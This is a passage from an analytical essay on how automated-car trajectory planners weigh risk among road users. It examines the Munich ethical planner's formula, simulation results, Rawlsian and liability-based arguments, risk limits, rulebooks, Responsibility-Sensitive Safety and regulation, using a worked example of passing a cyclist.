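Harm in a serious crash is a sizeable fraction of 1, while risk in normal driving is a few millionths, so adding them can leave all but one of the rules with almost no effect.

In the cyclist example, suppose all the weights are equal, nobody is responsible for the danger, and γ is 1. The total-risk cost favours the close pass by 0.33 millionths, since its average is 3 and the centre line's is 3.33. The equality cost favours the centre line by 4.67 millionths. The maximin cost favours the close pass by 0.3, or 300,000 millionths, so it determines the choice. The equality cost would need a weight tens of thousands of times larger to change the result.

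Geisslinger explains that the exponent, γ, is meant to bring the average maximin cost into a similar range to the other costs. A number between 0 and 1 shrinks as its exponent grows, so a large enough γ does this. With γ at 55, the head-on harm of 0.8 shrinks to about 4.7 millionths and the cyclist's 0.5 to almost zero. The other two rules together favour the centre line by only 4.33 millionths, so the car still passes close to the cyclist. With γ at 56, the head-on cost falls to about 3.7 millionths and the car moves out towards the centre line, yet it is hard to imagine a moral argument for choosing 56 over 55.

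No single exponent suits every scene either. With an exponent of 56, a possible crash with harm 0.9 counts for about 2,700 millionths and again outweighs everything else, while one with harm 0.5 has no measurable effect. The maximin rule would then dominate on fast roads and have almost no effect on slow ones, although the designers never decided that it should.

The Munich group left the weights open in their paper and hoped that society would agree on them, perhaps with different values in different countries. Society would also have to agree on the exponent. People who asked for equal weights might believe they had given the principles equal influence, even though the exponent had already determined which one would prevail.

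Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to the planner in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. They cite two rival books on medical ethics. *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by Beauchamp and Childress, gives doctors a short list of principles to balance against one another. In *Bioethics*, Gert, Culver and Clouser object that such a list provides no method for settling conflicts between the principles. The objection also applies to the Munich formula. The formula settles every conflict by producing a number, but that number depends on weights that the principles don't supply.

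### When adding danger improves the score

A rule for sharing risk should at least never make a car endanger someone without benefiting anyone else. Two parts of the Munich formula can violate this requirement.

When the equality rule's weight is too high, the rule can favour raising one person's risk without helping anyone else. Near the centre line, the passenger, the cyclist and the oncoming driver face risks of 4, 2 and 4. The total-risk cost is 3.33 and the equality cost is 1.33, so with equal weights they sum to 4.67. If the car drifts slightly towards the cyclist, the cyclist's risk rises to 4 and the other two risks stay the same. The total-risk cost rises to 4, but the equality cost falls to zero, so the sum falls to 4 and the drift counts as an improvement. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it can occur for any number of people once the equality weight is more than half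 the total-risk weight.

A planner that tried to equalise everyone's total risk would also push danger onto other road users. The car has less information about the dangers they face, so its own total risk looks too high by comparison. Geisslinger avoids this by comparing the risks from each possible collision separately.

The responsibility rule has a more serious flaw, at least in the preprint. The total-risk cost divides each person's risk by the number of people, but the responsibility cost doesn't. Each person's risk therefore counts for

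w_B × (1/n − r)

in the two terms together. With three people in the scene, this becomes negative as soon as someone's share of responsibility exceeds one-third. Suppose the cyclist is riding at night without lights and the software sets r at 0.5. In the close pass, the total-risk cost is 3 and the responsibility cost is 4.5, so the two terms come to −1.5. A trajectory with no risk to anyone would score 0. On these terms alone, the planner would rather endanger the cyclist than wait.

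The threshold falls as the number of people rises. With twenty people it is 5%, and even the small share of responsibility that the planner assigns to every motor vehicle could exceed it. Geisslinger and colleagues write that using the same weight for both terms prevents the planner from increasing a responsible person's risk without any benefit, but that is true only if both terms are also divided by n, the number of people.

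Geisslinger recognises in his dissertation that the subtraction "bears substantial danger", because the car could try to increase the responsible person's risk. He divides the responsibility cost by the number of people, which changes each person's factor to w_B × (1 − r) ÷ n. Since r is always below 1, this factor can't become negative. The close pass then scores 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is worse than waiting. The cyclist's risk still counts, but half as much as it would with working lights.

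### How the planner performed in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested three planners in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving scenes. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were built by hand to be dangerous. They included cities, country roads and highways in the United States, Europe and China. The ethical planner gave equal weight to the total-risk, equality and maximin rules. The selfish planner minimised only the automated car's risk, and the standard planner ignored risk.

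The other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car. This made the three planners easy to compare, but a vehicle could roll slowly into the back of the automated car when a real driver would have braked. The Munich group left out the responsibility rule because they couldn't test it when only the automated car could avoid a collision.

In a comparison of the 100 highest risks that each planner produced for each group of road users, both planners that took account of risk lowered it for everyone. The ethical planner exposed the automated car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but it exposed other people to less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. In the simulated crashes, though, people outside the car suffered similar harm under both planners.

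Geisslinger later repeated the comparison with unequal weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin, which came from the average answers in an online survey. He also tested each rule on its own. The table shows the harm from all crashes in the 2,000 scenarios. The figures for other vehicles are his totals for everyone outside the car minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

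| Planner | Automated car | Other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Ethical (all three) | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

A total of 15 means about 15 serious injuries or deaths if each vehicle carries one person. That is far more than 2,000 ordinary drives would produce, because many of the scenes were designed to be hard. In a 2023 competition on CommonRoad scenarios, the winning programs solved only 36% of them in the first phase and 50% in the second. The automated car's figures are high partly because it could also hit fixed objects or the edge of the road, which the other vehicles could not.

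Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half, from 3.41 to 1.50. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm to the automated car, whose own harm rose by 0.51. But harm to people in other vehicles rose about twice as much, by 1.07. Cyclists and pedestrians were safer partly because other drivers and passengers, who had no say, were less safe.

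The planner that minimised only total risk did almost as well for vulnerable road users as the full mixture, and slightly better for everyone else. Their overall totals differ by 0.31, less than the harm of one severe crash, so the test can't show which planner is better. Most of the gain for cyclists and pedestrians seems to come from counting their risk at all, and the equality and maximin rules seem to add little.

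Maximin alone gave a total close to the standard planner's, and it left vulnerable road users with more harm than the selfish planner did. This may be because a planner that ignores probability can steer away from a severe but very unlikely crash and into a milder but likely one. Equality alone protected vulnerable road users best, but its total was more than a third higher than when minimising total risk.

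Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical planners usually chose nearly the same path, and that their effects became visible only over many scenarios. In a few scenes, however, the trajectories chosen under two different rules were on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. He suggests collecting such scenes to test the ethics of other companies' cars without access to their software.

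### What people would agree to behind a veil of ignorance

A poor result in simulation doesn't refute the philosophical argument for maximin. Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, bases a complete collision rule on it. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each possible action. It then works out which action a self-interested person would accept from Rawls's original position, an imaginary bargain in which people choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. Leben follows Rawls in assuming that such people would use maximin, so the car picks the action that makes the lowest probability of survival as high as possible.

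The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) described the proposal as seemingly feasible. It contrasted Leben's rule with a "Randian algorithm", named after the novelist Ayn Rand, that would put the driver's interests above a pedestrian's.

Leben's rule and the Munich maximin rule both go back to Rawls, but they give opposite answers in the cyclist example. If the risk figures are treated as each person's chance of dying, the worst-off person is the cyclist in the close pass, at 9 in a million. Near the centre line, nobody's risk is above 4 in a million. A car following Leben's rule would therefore move out, while one following the Munich maximin rule would pass close, because that rule depends only on how bad a crash would be.

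In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Keeling (2018) rejects Leben's proposal. Geisslinger cites published criticism that it gives too much weight to the worst-off person. In an invented case, one action gives one person a 49% chance of survival and leaves nine others safe, while another gives all ten a 50% chance. Leben's rule selects the second action because it improves the worst-off person's chances by one percentage point, even though it raises the expected number of deaths from about half a person to five.

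People in the original position might not choose maximin. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) describes an argument by Gogoll and Müller that starts from a similar ignorance but concludes that total harm should be minimised. Nobody can foresee which position they will occupy in a future crash, so a self-interested person should treat every position as equally likely. Their expected result under any rule is then the average over everyone, so they should choose the rule with the best average. The economist John Harsanyi had used the same reasoning to defend utilitarianism.

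In the cyclist example, a person with a one-third chance of being each of the three people faces a risk of 3 in the close pass and 3.33 near the centre line, which are the values of J_B in the Munich formula. Someone behind the veil would choose the total-risk rule if they cared only about their average prospects, and maximin if they cared only about the worst position. The veil removes personal bias, but it doesn't determine how cautious people should be. Rawls defended maximin for choosing the basic institutions of a society, where he thought people behind the veil would have no probabilities. A planner does have probabilities, though imperfect ones, so the case for using his rule here is weaker.

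Gogoll and Müller's version has its own weakness, because they assume that real people don't know which position they will be in. Someone who cycles everywhere and never travels by car knows quite well that she is likely to be the cyclist. She has good reason to object to a rule that gives her the same average risk as everyone else on the assumption that she might be the passenger.

Gogoll and Müller argue that letting owners choose whether their cars protect the people inside or minimise harm to everyone creates a prisoner's dilemma. Each owner would do better by choosing protection, whatever the others did, but if all of them chose it, they would all be worse off than if all had minimised harm. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the harm-minimising setting should be mandatory. According to Geisslinger, EU legislation of August 2022 already forbids fully automated vehicles from ranking the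 lives of people outside below those of people inside.

### Responsibility for creating the risk

Behind the veil, people in a crash are interchangeable. Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that they often aren't, because some of them created the danger. In his main example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver, Ricky, can't brake in time. She must either hit the students or steer onto the footpath, where a man called Sven is walking back to work. Minimising harm would mean steering towards Sven. Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong, because the students, not Sven, made the choice that put somebody's life at risk.

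He argues that the students have become liable to the harm, meaning that letting it fall on them would not violate their rights. He doesn't claim that they deserve to die. He takes the idea of liability from the philosophy of self-defence, particularly the work of Jeff McMahan. In McMahan's most disputed case, freak circumstances send a careful driver's well-maintained car towards a pedestrian. McMahan considers the driver liable to be killed in self-defence because he chose to do something he knew could endanger others. Liability comes in degrees, and a careful driver's is low, so if the danger can be shared, the pedestrian should accept a small part of it.

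The users of an automated car should therefore, by default, bear more of the danger than innocent outsiders. The user chose to travel by car and gets the benefit. In the cyclist example, the two outsiders face a combined risk of 9 if the car passes close to the cyclist and 6 if it moves near the centre line. A designer who followed Kauppinen would have some reason to make the car move out, even though this raises the passenger's risk from 0 to 4.

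The Munich planner applies the same idea through its r values. It gives every motor vehicle a small share of responsibility based on its mass, because heavy and fast vehicles create most of the danger on the road. With Geisslinger's corrected formula, an r just above one-eighth for both the passenger and the oncoming driver is enough to make the centre line the better option under the total-risk rule.

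The planner also gives less weight to the risk of road users who would be responsible for a collision. For each road user, it calculates a reachable set, the area that the person could physically reach while obeying traffic law. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's reachable set, for instance because the cyclist would have to run a red light to get there, the planner treats the cyclist as responsible for avoiding it. Someone who drives into the vehicle ahead also counts as responsible. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of automated cars and counting on them to stop. That could work only if pedestrians knew about the reduced weight. The group leave open how large the reduction should be for each offence.

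A bigger difficulty is that responsibility depends on facts a car can't detect. The Munich group contrast a careless pedestrian who runs into the road with one who is running for his life. Both leave their reachable sets in the same way. Geisslinger adds a case where another vehicle swerves because of a third one beyond the range of the automated car's sensors. The automated car could assign responsibility to the swerving driver for a sensible reaction to a danger it hasn't detected.

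Kauppinen counts this against automated driving itself. Human drivers can make quick, fallible judgements about who is to blame, as Ricky does when she recognises the students. He thinks machines are worse at this, which gives some reason to restrict them where they have to deal with many people. The injuries that automation could prevent weigh against restricting it. The case for restriction is also weaker for ordinary passing decisions, because they don't require a split-second judgement about who caused an emergency.

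*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans and colleagues, 2020) presents Ethical Valence Theory, in which road users have moral claims of different strengths on how a vehicle behaves, and the vehicle tries to reconcile these claims when it acts. The theory is meant to let designers represent several moral positions and find out which of them people will accept, rather than to fix one correct set of strengths.

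A small difference in the strength of a claim can change what the car does. If the cyclist's claim counts for 15% more than each of the other two in the passing example, the weighted totals are 10.35 for the close pass and 10.3 for the centre line, so the car moves out. A designer could justify the extra 15% by the cyclist's lack of protection, but the harm figure of 0.5 already includes that vulnerability, so the adjustment might count it twice. The method can also represent so many moral positions that it gives little help in choosing among them. It could even represent a preference for young people over old ones, which the German ethics commission on automated driving rules out.

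### People who were not involved

Kauppinen protects Sven because other people caused the danger. Hübner and White would protect someone like Sven even if nobody were at fault. They distinguish people already involved in an impending crash from people the car would have to bring into it, and argue that minimising harm ignores this difference.

Hübner and White compare Gogoll and Müller's argument for harm-minimising cars to the survival lottery, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Harris. In Harris's imagined society, organ transplants are perfect and everyone has a lottery number. Whenever two or more patients need different organs, a computer draws a number, and doctors kill the person who holds it to save the patients. Fewer people die overall, and each member of the society has a better chance of living, so a self-interested person who didn't know their future position should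 welcome the scheme. Most people find it appalling. Gogoll and Müller's argument has the same structure, so if it can't justify the lottery, something is missing from it.

Hübner and White would keep harm minimisation but add constraints that protect uninvolved people. They would base these constraints on one of two ideas from the first papers on the trolley problem. Foot distinguished a negative right not to be harmed from a positive right to be helped, and thought the negative right was normally stronger. Judith Jarvis Thomson compared the strength of people's claims against interference.

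Such a constraint is clear when a car could escape a crash by mounting the pavement, but less clear in traffic. The oncoming driver in the passing example is in his own lane and has nothing to do with the cyclist, so he seems uninvolved. If the constraint forbade imposing any risk on him, the car could never move towards the centre line, and by the same reasoning it could hardly drive at all. The survival lottery kills a known person for certain, whereas the pass exposes an unknown driver to a 4-in-a-million risk. A designer could apply the constraint only above some level of risk, but would then have to choose the level.

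Paulo and Kirchmair returned to these questions in a 2025 book. Hölzer (2025) reviews it from an engineer's point of view in *Enter Technico*. Paulo and Kirchmair think a car may change course to avoid a greater harm, but object to using a person as a means of preventing harm. In their Microcar case, an empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to steer a small automated car with one passenger into its path. They consider this impermissible. Hölzer replies that philosophers have never agreed on an explanation for such judgements, and that Thomson later gave up her view that a bystander may divert the trolley. He would make braking the default in a crash and not use evasive manoeuvres that redirect the danger.

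A car that brakes in a straight line rarely brings new people into a crash. Geisslinger mentions Davnall's similar argument that braking this way is always the least risky response, but also cites work showing that the argument fails when the obstacles are at different distances, and that swerving can sometimes be better than emergency braking. Braking by default would then protect some bystanders but allow injuries that a swerve could have prevented. It also doesn't help with an ordinary pass, where the car has to choose a position long before any emergency.

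German constitutional law suggests a way to reconcile protecting individuals with reducing total casualties. The German ethics commission rejects sacrificing innocent people for others, because that treats them as mere instruments. Geisslinger explains that software that minimises casualties may still be defensible, since nobody knows during programming who the victims will be, but only if it reduces every road user's risk equally. He believes his risk assessment meets this condition, but the reductions in his simulations were unequal. Compared with the standard planner, the ethical planner cut harm by about 81% for vulnerable road users, 51% for people in other vehicles and 23% for those in the automated car.

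## Trading risk against speed, comfort and traffic rules

Waiting behind the cyclist is safer than either way of passing, so a planner that minimised only risk would wait as long as the cyclist stayed ahead. It would make the same choice at every junction and parked van, and the car would hardly move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and Geisslinger and colleagues cite it as a reason every automated car has to accept some risk. Even a stationary car isn't perfectly safe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car that is surrounded by other vehicles and can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it.

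Designers usually use one of three methods to let the car make progress despite some risk. They minimise a weighted sum of risk and delay, accept any risk below a set limit, or rank the car's goals in strict order of priority. Many planning systems combine these methods.

### The price of a second

In normal driving, the Munich planner adds up penalties for risk, discomfort and poor progress. Any such sum determines how much extra danger can be offset by a given saving in time.

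Suppose that waiting behind the cyclist takes 20 seconds longer than passing and carries a total risk of 1 in a million, against 9 in a million for the close pass. Passing then saves 20 seconds and adds a risk of 8 in a million. If the planner treats one unit of harm as equal to T seconds of travel time, and nothing else differs, it passes when

(8 ÷ 1,000,000) × T < 20 seconds

This is true when T is below 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. One unit of harm on the Munich scale is a serious injury or death that is certain to happen, so passing here means counting a serious injury or death as a smaller loss than 29 days of travel. In a million such encounters, passing would save about 231 days of travel time and add eight serious injuries or deaths.

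Few people would defend that exchange, but the risks in the example are invented and far too high for routine driving. If they were all a thousand times lower, the car would pass at any weight below 79 years of travel time, which is about a lifetime, and the choice would be easier to defend. A designer therefore can't judge a weight without knowing how accurate the risk figures are. Underestimating every collision probability by a factor of ten has the same effect as cutting the weight on risk to a tenth.

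The designer also has to decide whose time to count. If three more drivers are stuck behind the automated car, the total delay is 80 seconds and the break-even weight rises to about 116 days of delay per unit of harm. If each unit of harm is weighted at ten years, saving 127 people 20 seconds each would be enough to justify the pass. The cyclist would bear nearly all the extra danger and save no time. A weighted sum allows many small conveniences to outweigh one person's safety, just as the total-risk rule allows many small risks to outweigh a large one.

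The Google patent discussed in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* contains such an exchange rate. It assigns a magnitude of 20,000 to a collision with an oncoming vehicle and 50 to interference with a planned right turn, so one crash counts as much as 400 spoiled turns. If the car has planned to turn, the spoiled turn is certain and its penalty is 50, while the unlikely crash has a penalty of only 2. The turn therefore counts much more than the crash risk in the car's decision to stay in its lane. The patent's figures are only illustrative, but every weighted sum implies a similar exchange rate, even if its designer has never calculated it.

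### A limit on acceptable risk

The Munich planner sorts trajectories into four validity levels before it compares their costs. The lowest level contains trajectories that the car can't physically drive, such as a turn too tight for its speed. The second contains those that would end in a collision if everyone moved as predicted. The third contains those that avoid a predicted collision but exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and the top level contains the valid ones. The planner picks the lowest-cost trajectory from the highest level that isn't empty.

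The planner weighs risk against comfort and progress only among valid trajectories. If there are none, it minimises the risk cost alone until one becomes available again. Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of a car that stays behind cyclists because overtaking them would exceed the risk limit and following them would not.

In the passing scene, suppose the limit on each person's risk is 5 in a million. The close pass exposes the cyclist to a risk of 9 in a million, so the planner rejects it. Passing near the centre line exposes nobody to more than 4 in a million, so the planner uses the weights to choose between passing there and waiting. With a limit of 3 in a million, the car would have to wait, however many people it delayed.

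A limit protects individuals in a way that a weighted sum doesn't, but it has weaknesses. A car can choose a trajectory just below the limit to save a few seconds, but not one just above it, even to save an hour. The limit also applies to each trajectory separately, although risks add up over a journey. If fifty cars pass a cyclist near the centre line during one ride, each staying within the limit and posing a risk to her of 2 in a million, her total risk is about 100 in a million.

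The planner also has to look far enough ahead to detect the risk. The Munich group simulated a car behind a slow scooter on a rural road with a stream of oncoming trucks. Without a limit on risk, the penalty for driving slowly outweighed the risk, and the car overtook. With a limit of 1 in 10 million, it stayed behind the scooter. This worked when the planner looked two seconds ahead. With only one second, it couldn't assess the danger of overtaking properly, so it could start overtaking before the risk appeared in its calculation.

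A stricter limit on acceptable risk doesn't always make traffic safer. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023) reports that lower limits can reduce risk in 2,000 simulated scenarios. When the Munich group added limits to their ethical planner, total harm fell from 15.21 with no limit to 12.00 with a limit of 1 in 100,000, but rose to 12.73 with a limit of 1 in a million. The group suspects that the car sometimes caused accidents by slowing or stopping, because the simulated road users never braked for it. We therefore can't tell from these figures which limit would be best on a real road.

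Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a final value for the limit. They point out that authorities already limit risk indirectly, through speed limits and rules on following distance. *Maximum Acceptable Risk* starts from regulators' practice of approving medicines by comparing risks with benefits, and estimates an acceptable level of risk by comparing automated cars with other kinds of transport.

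### Ranking the rules

If safety strictly comes first, delay affects a planner's choice only when two trajectories are equally safe. Calculated risks are almost never exactly equal, so delay would almost never matter, and the car would freeze again.

Censi and colleagues developed a more flexible kind of ranking called a rulebook. Each rule measures how badly a trajectory fails to meet some goal, with zero for full compliance, so a rule can cover passenger comfort as well as stopping at a red light. One rule may outrank another or have the same rank, and some pairs of rules have no ranking. In Wongpiromsarn's examples, avoiding collisions outranks using the turn signals correctly, but protecting property and protecting animals can't be compared. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

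Wongpiromsarn adds a tolerance to each rule:

violation = the larger of (risk − tolerance) and 0

All trajectories within the tolerance count as equally good under that rule, so lower-ranked rules can decide between them. This keeps the car from freezing, but it means a workable ranking needs the same kind of limit the Munich planner uses.

The example of a car driving towards pedestrians on a pavement shows how much the tolerances matter. Its rulebook ranks avoiding pedestrians first and keeping to the lane second. Traffic flow and passenger comfort rank below both, with no order between them. If the car has no tolerance for a collision, it must either brake hard to a stop or move a metre out of its lane. It brakes, even if the next lane is empty, because lane-keeping outranks flow and comfort. If the designer allows it to leave its lane by one metre, it moves over instead, although the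 ranking hasn't changed.

Rulebooks make a car's choices easier to explain than a weighted sum does. Wongpiromsarn proves that if a rejected trajectory was less risky under one rule, the chosen trajectory must have some chance of doing better under a rule that doesn't rank lower. An engineer can tell a regulator which rule that was. But the explanation depends on how the rules are ranked, and Wongpiromsarn cites research showing that people disagree about the best way to drive.

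A rulebook can also leave out who gets hurt. The collision rule in the pedestrian example measures only the square of the impact speed, so hitting one person counts the same as hitting three at that speed. The designer could add a rule about how risk is divided among people, but would then have to rank it against the other rules. If the designer leaves two rules unranked against each other, there may be several best trajectories, and the car needs another way to choose between them.

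Traffic law is especially hard to rank. Wongpiromsarn describes a highway with a speed limit of 65 mph where most people drive at 80 mph. An automated car may increase the risk of a crash either by keeping to the limit or by matching the traffic. Ranking safety above the law would let the car speed whenever speeding was safer according to its risk model, while ranking the law first would keep it at 65 mph even when that was more dangerous.

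Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts about a case closer to the passing scene. An automated car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed, on a road with a solid double line that cars may not cross. The opposite lane is empty, and the passenger will be on time for an important meeting only if the car keeps its speed. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about obeying traffic rules. Suryana and colleagues therefore propose that a car may depart from the law, within limits, when strict obedience would undermine something more important.

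All 18 experts worked in research or industry, so their views don't show what cyclists would accept. The scenario also makes the law look more separate from safety than it is. Road authorities often paint a double line where drivers can't see far enough ahead to overtake safely, so the line is evidence of danger. Even if the car's sensors detect no traffic in the lane, there may be some beyond their range.

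### Safe distances and the duty of care

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems, asked what a careful driver owes to others rather than how much risk is worth taking. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas. It is meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident and leaves enough room to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They argue that there would be no accidents if every vehicle followed the model.

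The best-known formula gives the minimum safe distance behind another vehicle. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) sets it out as:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the car behind, v_f is the speed of the vehicle in front, and ρ is the response time of the car behind. The formula assumes the worst case within set bounds, in which the vehicle in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The car behind keeps accelerating at rate a until it responds, then brakes at only b_min, the gentlest braking assumed for it. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before responding, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance the vehicle in front needs to stop.

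Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the designer assumes that the car behind will also brake at 8 m/s², the distance drops to about 13 metres. The result therefore depends heavily on what the formula's users consider reasonable braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and say that developers should settle the parameters in discussion with regulators.

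"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for a model that engineers can verify mathematically, because test driving could never provide enough evidence. It puts the human fatality rate at one per million hours of driving and argues that society would demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Demonstrating that rate would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. A car that causes one death per million hours on average still has a 37% chance of completing a million hours without one.

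In the passing scene, RSS sets the minimum distance the car must keep behind the cyclist, and a similar formula sets the minimum gap at the side. RSS doesn't rank options that meet these minimums. It treats a two-metre gap beside the cyclist as no better than a one-metre gap when one metre is required, and it doesn't compare the cyclist's risk with the oncoming driver's. A planner that uses RSS as a constraint still needs an objective to choose among the permitted trajectories.

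Another problem with focusing on blame is that a car could keep every required distance and still be in a crash that it could have prevented by driving more cautiously. The allowance for reasonable mistakes reduces this problem, but someone has to decide which mistakes are reasonable. If the model allows for a 30-centimetre wobble and a cyclist swerves 80 centimetres around a pothole, the car could injure the cyclist while complying with the formula.

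The responses RSS requires in dangerous situations can also be harsh on passengers and waste fuel, according to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that very defensive cars would confuse human drivers and block traffic, so their model had to allow agile driving.

### Stopping as a fallback

Sometimes a car can't continue its journey, for example because a sensor has failed, it has left the conditions it was designed for, or it has crashed. It should then reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. A car that relies on a human as backup first prompts that person to take over, and if nobody responds, it slows down and stops by itself. A driverless taxi has to reach this state without a driver inside. Depending on the system and the road, the car may stop in its lane or look for a safer place at the roadside.

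Stopping immediately can be riskier than driving on to a safer place. Suppose a car loses a sensor on a fast road without a hard shoulder. Braking to a halt has a risk of 1 in a million, and standing in a live lane for ten minutes adds 2 in a million per minute, for a total of 21 in a million. Driving slowly to a lay-by has a risk of 6 in a million, and waiting there adds 1, for a total of 7. A planner that scores only the next few seconds would count the 1 for braking but not the 20 for standing in traffic.

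The right place to stop also depends on what the car has detected. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it while pulling over after a crash. Stopping can also cause wider problems if many cars do it at once. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that a power cut affecting traffic lights or an overloaded mobile network could disrupt hundreds of automated cars at the same time. If they all stopped where they were, they could block a road that ambulances needed.

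Braking before a crash is a separate question. Hölzer's case for making it the default starts from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems. It allows a car to swerve only under three conditions:

- Swerving is at least as safe as braking for the car's occupants and other road users.
- It doesn't cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
- It doesn't force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably hard.

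Hölzer doubts that a car can reliably check these conditions in an emergency. Other road users may react unpredictably, and the car may not have detected all of them. Leaving the road adds dangers such as a loose surface, a rollover or an obstacle. He reads Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving as requiring something similar, because a system can reduce harm by swerving only if it can foresee the result. He concludes that, until cars can handle this uncertainty, they should brake.

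Wongpiromsarn mentions a crash in Romania that supports Hölzer's concern about swerving. A Tesla steered around a person who had fallen into its path, entered the opposite lane and hit an oncoming car. But in Wongpiromsarn's example, moving one metre sideways protects the pedestrians without any braking. Hölzer's rule is therefore more convincing if it makes the car brake unless it has strong evidence that swerving is safer, rather than banning swerving altogether. Designers would have to decide how strong that evidence should be. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, which has to get its systems approved under these regulations, although he wrote the article as a doctoral researcher.

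### Who sets the values

For now, designers mostly decide how to balance safety, efficiency and ethics, according to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. Outsiders can learn only part of what they decide. For *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (2021), Martinho, Herber and colleagues read 86 reports from 29 companies with permits to test automated cars in California. In these reports, the companies gave priority to safety and cybersecurity and agreed that automated cars would not eliminate accidents. They did not directly discuss trolley-style dilemmas. The researchers concluded that the companies seemed to be trying to minimise liability by relying on traffic rules, collision avoidance and quick investigation of crashes.

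Companies wrote these reports for investors, customers and regulators, so the reports may differ from what engineers program. Still, a company that wants to minimise liability has a reason to prefer clear rules such as those in RSS, and less reason to protect people from harm for which no court would hold it responsible.

Mobileye's target of one death per billion hours is unusually specific for a published goal. Koopman and Widen say the industry usually makes a much simpler argument, that companies should be free to deploy automated cars if the cars reduce total road deaths. That goal leaves engineers a lot of room in setting the weights. A company can make its cars take smaller gaps and wait less, and still reduce total deaths if it has made driving safer in other ways.

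Users may also influence the trade-off. In 2022, a test version of Tesla's driver-assistance software let drivers choose between profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. Tesla recalled the software that year because it could roll through stop signs. A driver who chooses an assertive profile saves time, but other people bear part of the extra risk and can't change the setting.

Geisslinger and colleagues hope that society will agree on their planner's weights, but they also suggest that individuals may want different ones. These aims conflict if every user can change every weight. Letting users adjust comfort and pace while society limits the risk to each person could reconcile them. A user could then choose a slower, smoother ride, but not a faster one that raised a cyclist's risk above the limit.

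### How safe the law requires a car to be

Regulators usually describe the required level of safety by comparison with human drivers. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines UN Regulation 157, which applies to cars that may hand control back to a driver, and EU Regulation 2022/1426, which applies to fully automated ones. Both require manufacturers to show that a vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, meaning that the overall risk to occupants and other road users is no higher than with a competent and careful human driver.

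Nolte and colleagues note that both regulations set out what makes risk unreasonable but don't define risk. They add that both accept some remaining risk, and that the UN regulation refers to reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. They favour this relative idea of safety because a law requiring zero risk could keep automated cars off the road. But the word "overall" leaves it unclear whether a manufacturer may offset a higher risk to cyclists with a lower risk to passengers.

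The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar standard. The government must frame its safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and their use improves road safety in Great Britain. Under self-certification in the United States, manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet federal standards and can sell them without prior approval. In China, according to Hölzer, the government responded to a serious accident by telling carmakers not to advertise driver-assistance systems as "smart driving" or "autonomous driving". That measure concerns what buyers believe about a system and doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

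Being as safe as a careful and competent driver is harder than being as safe as the average one, since the average includes drunk, tired and distracted people. The German ethics commission asked only for a positive balance of risks, meaning less harm than human drivers cause. Koopman and Widen cite a report that popularised the idea of deploying automated cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers. They also cite a study in which people would tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers but would broadly accept only cars a hundred times as safe.

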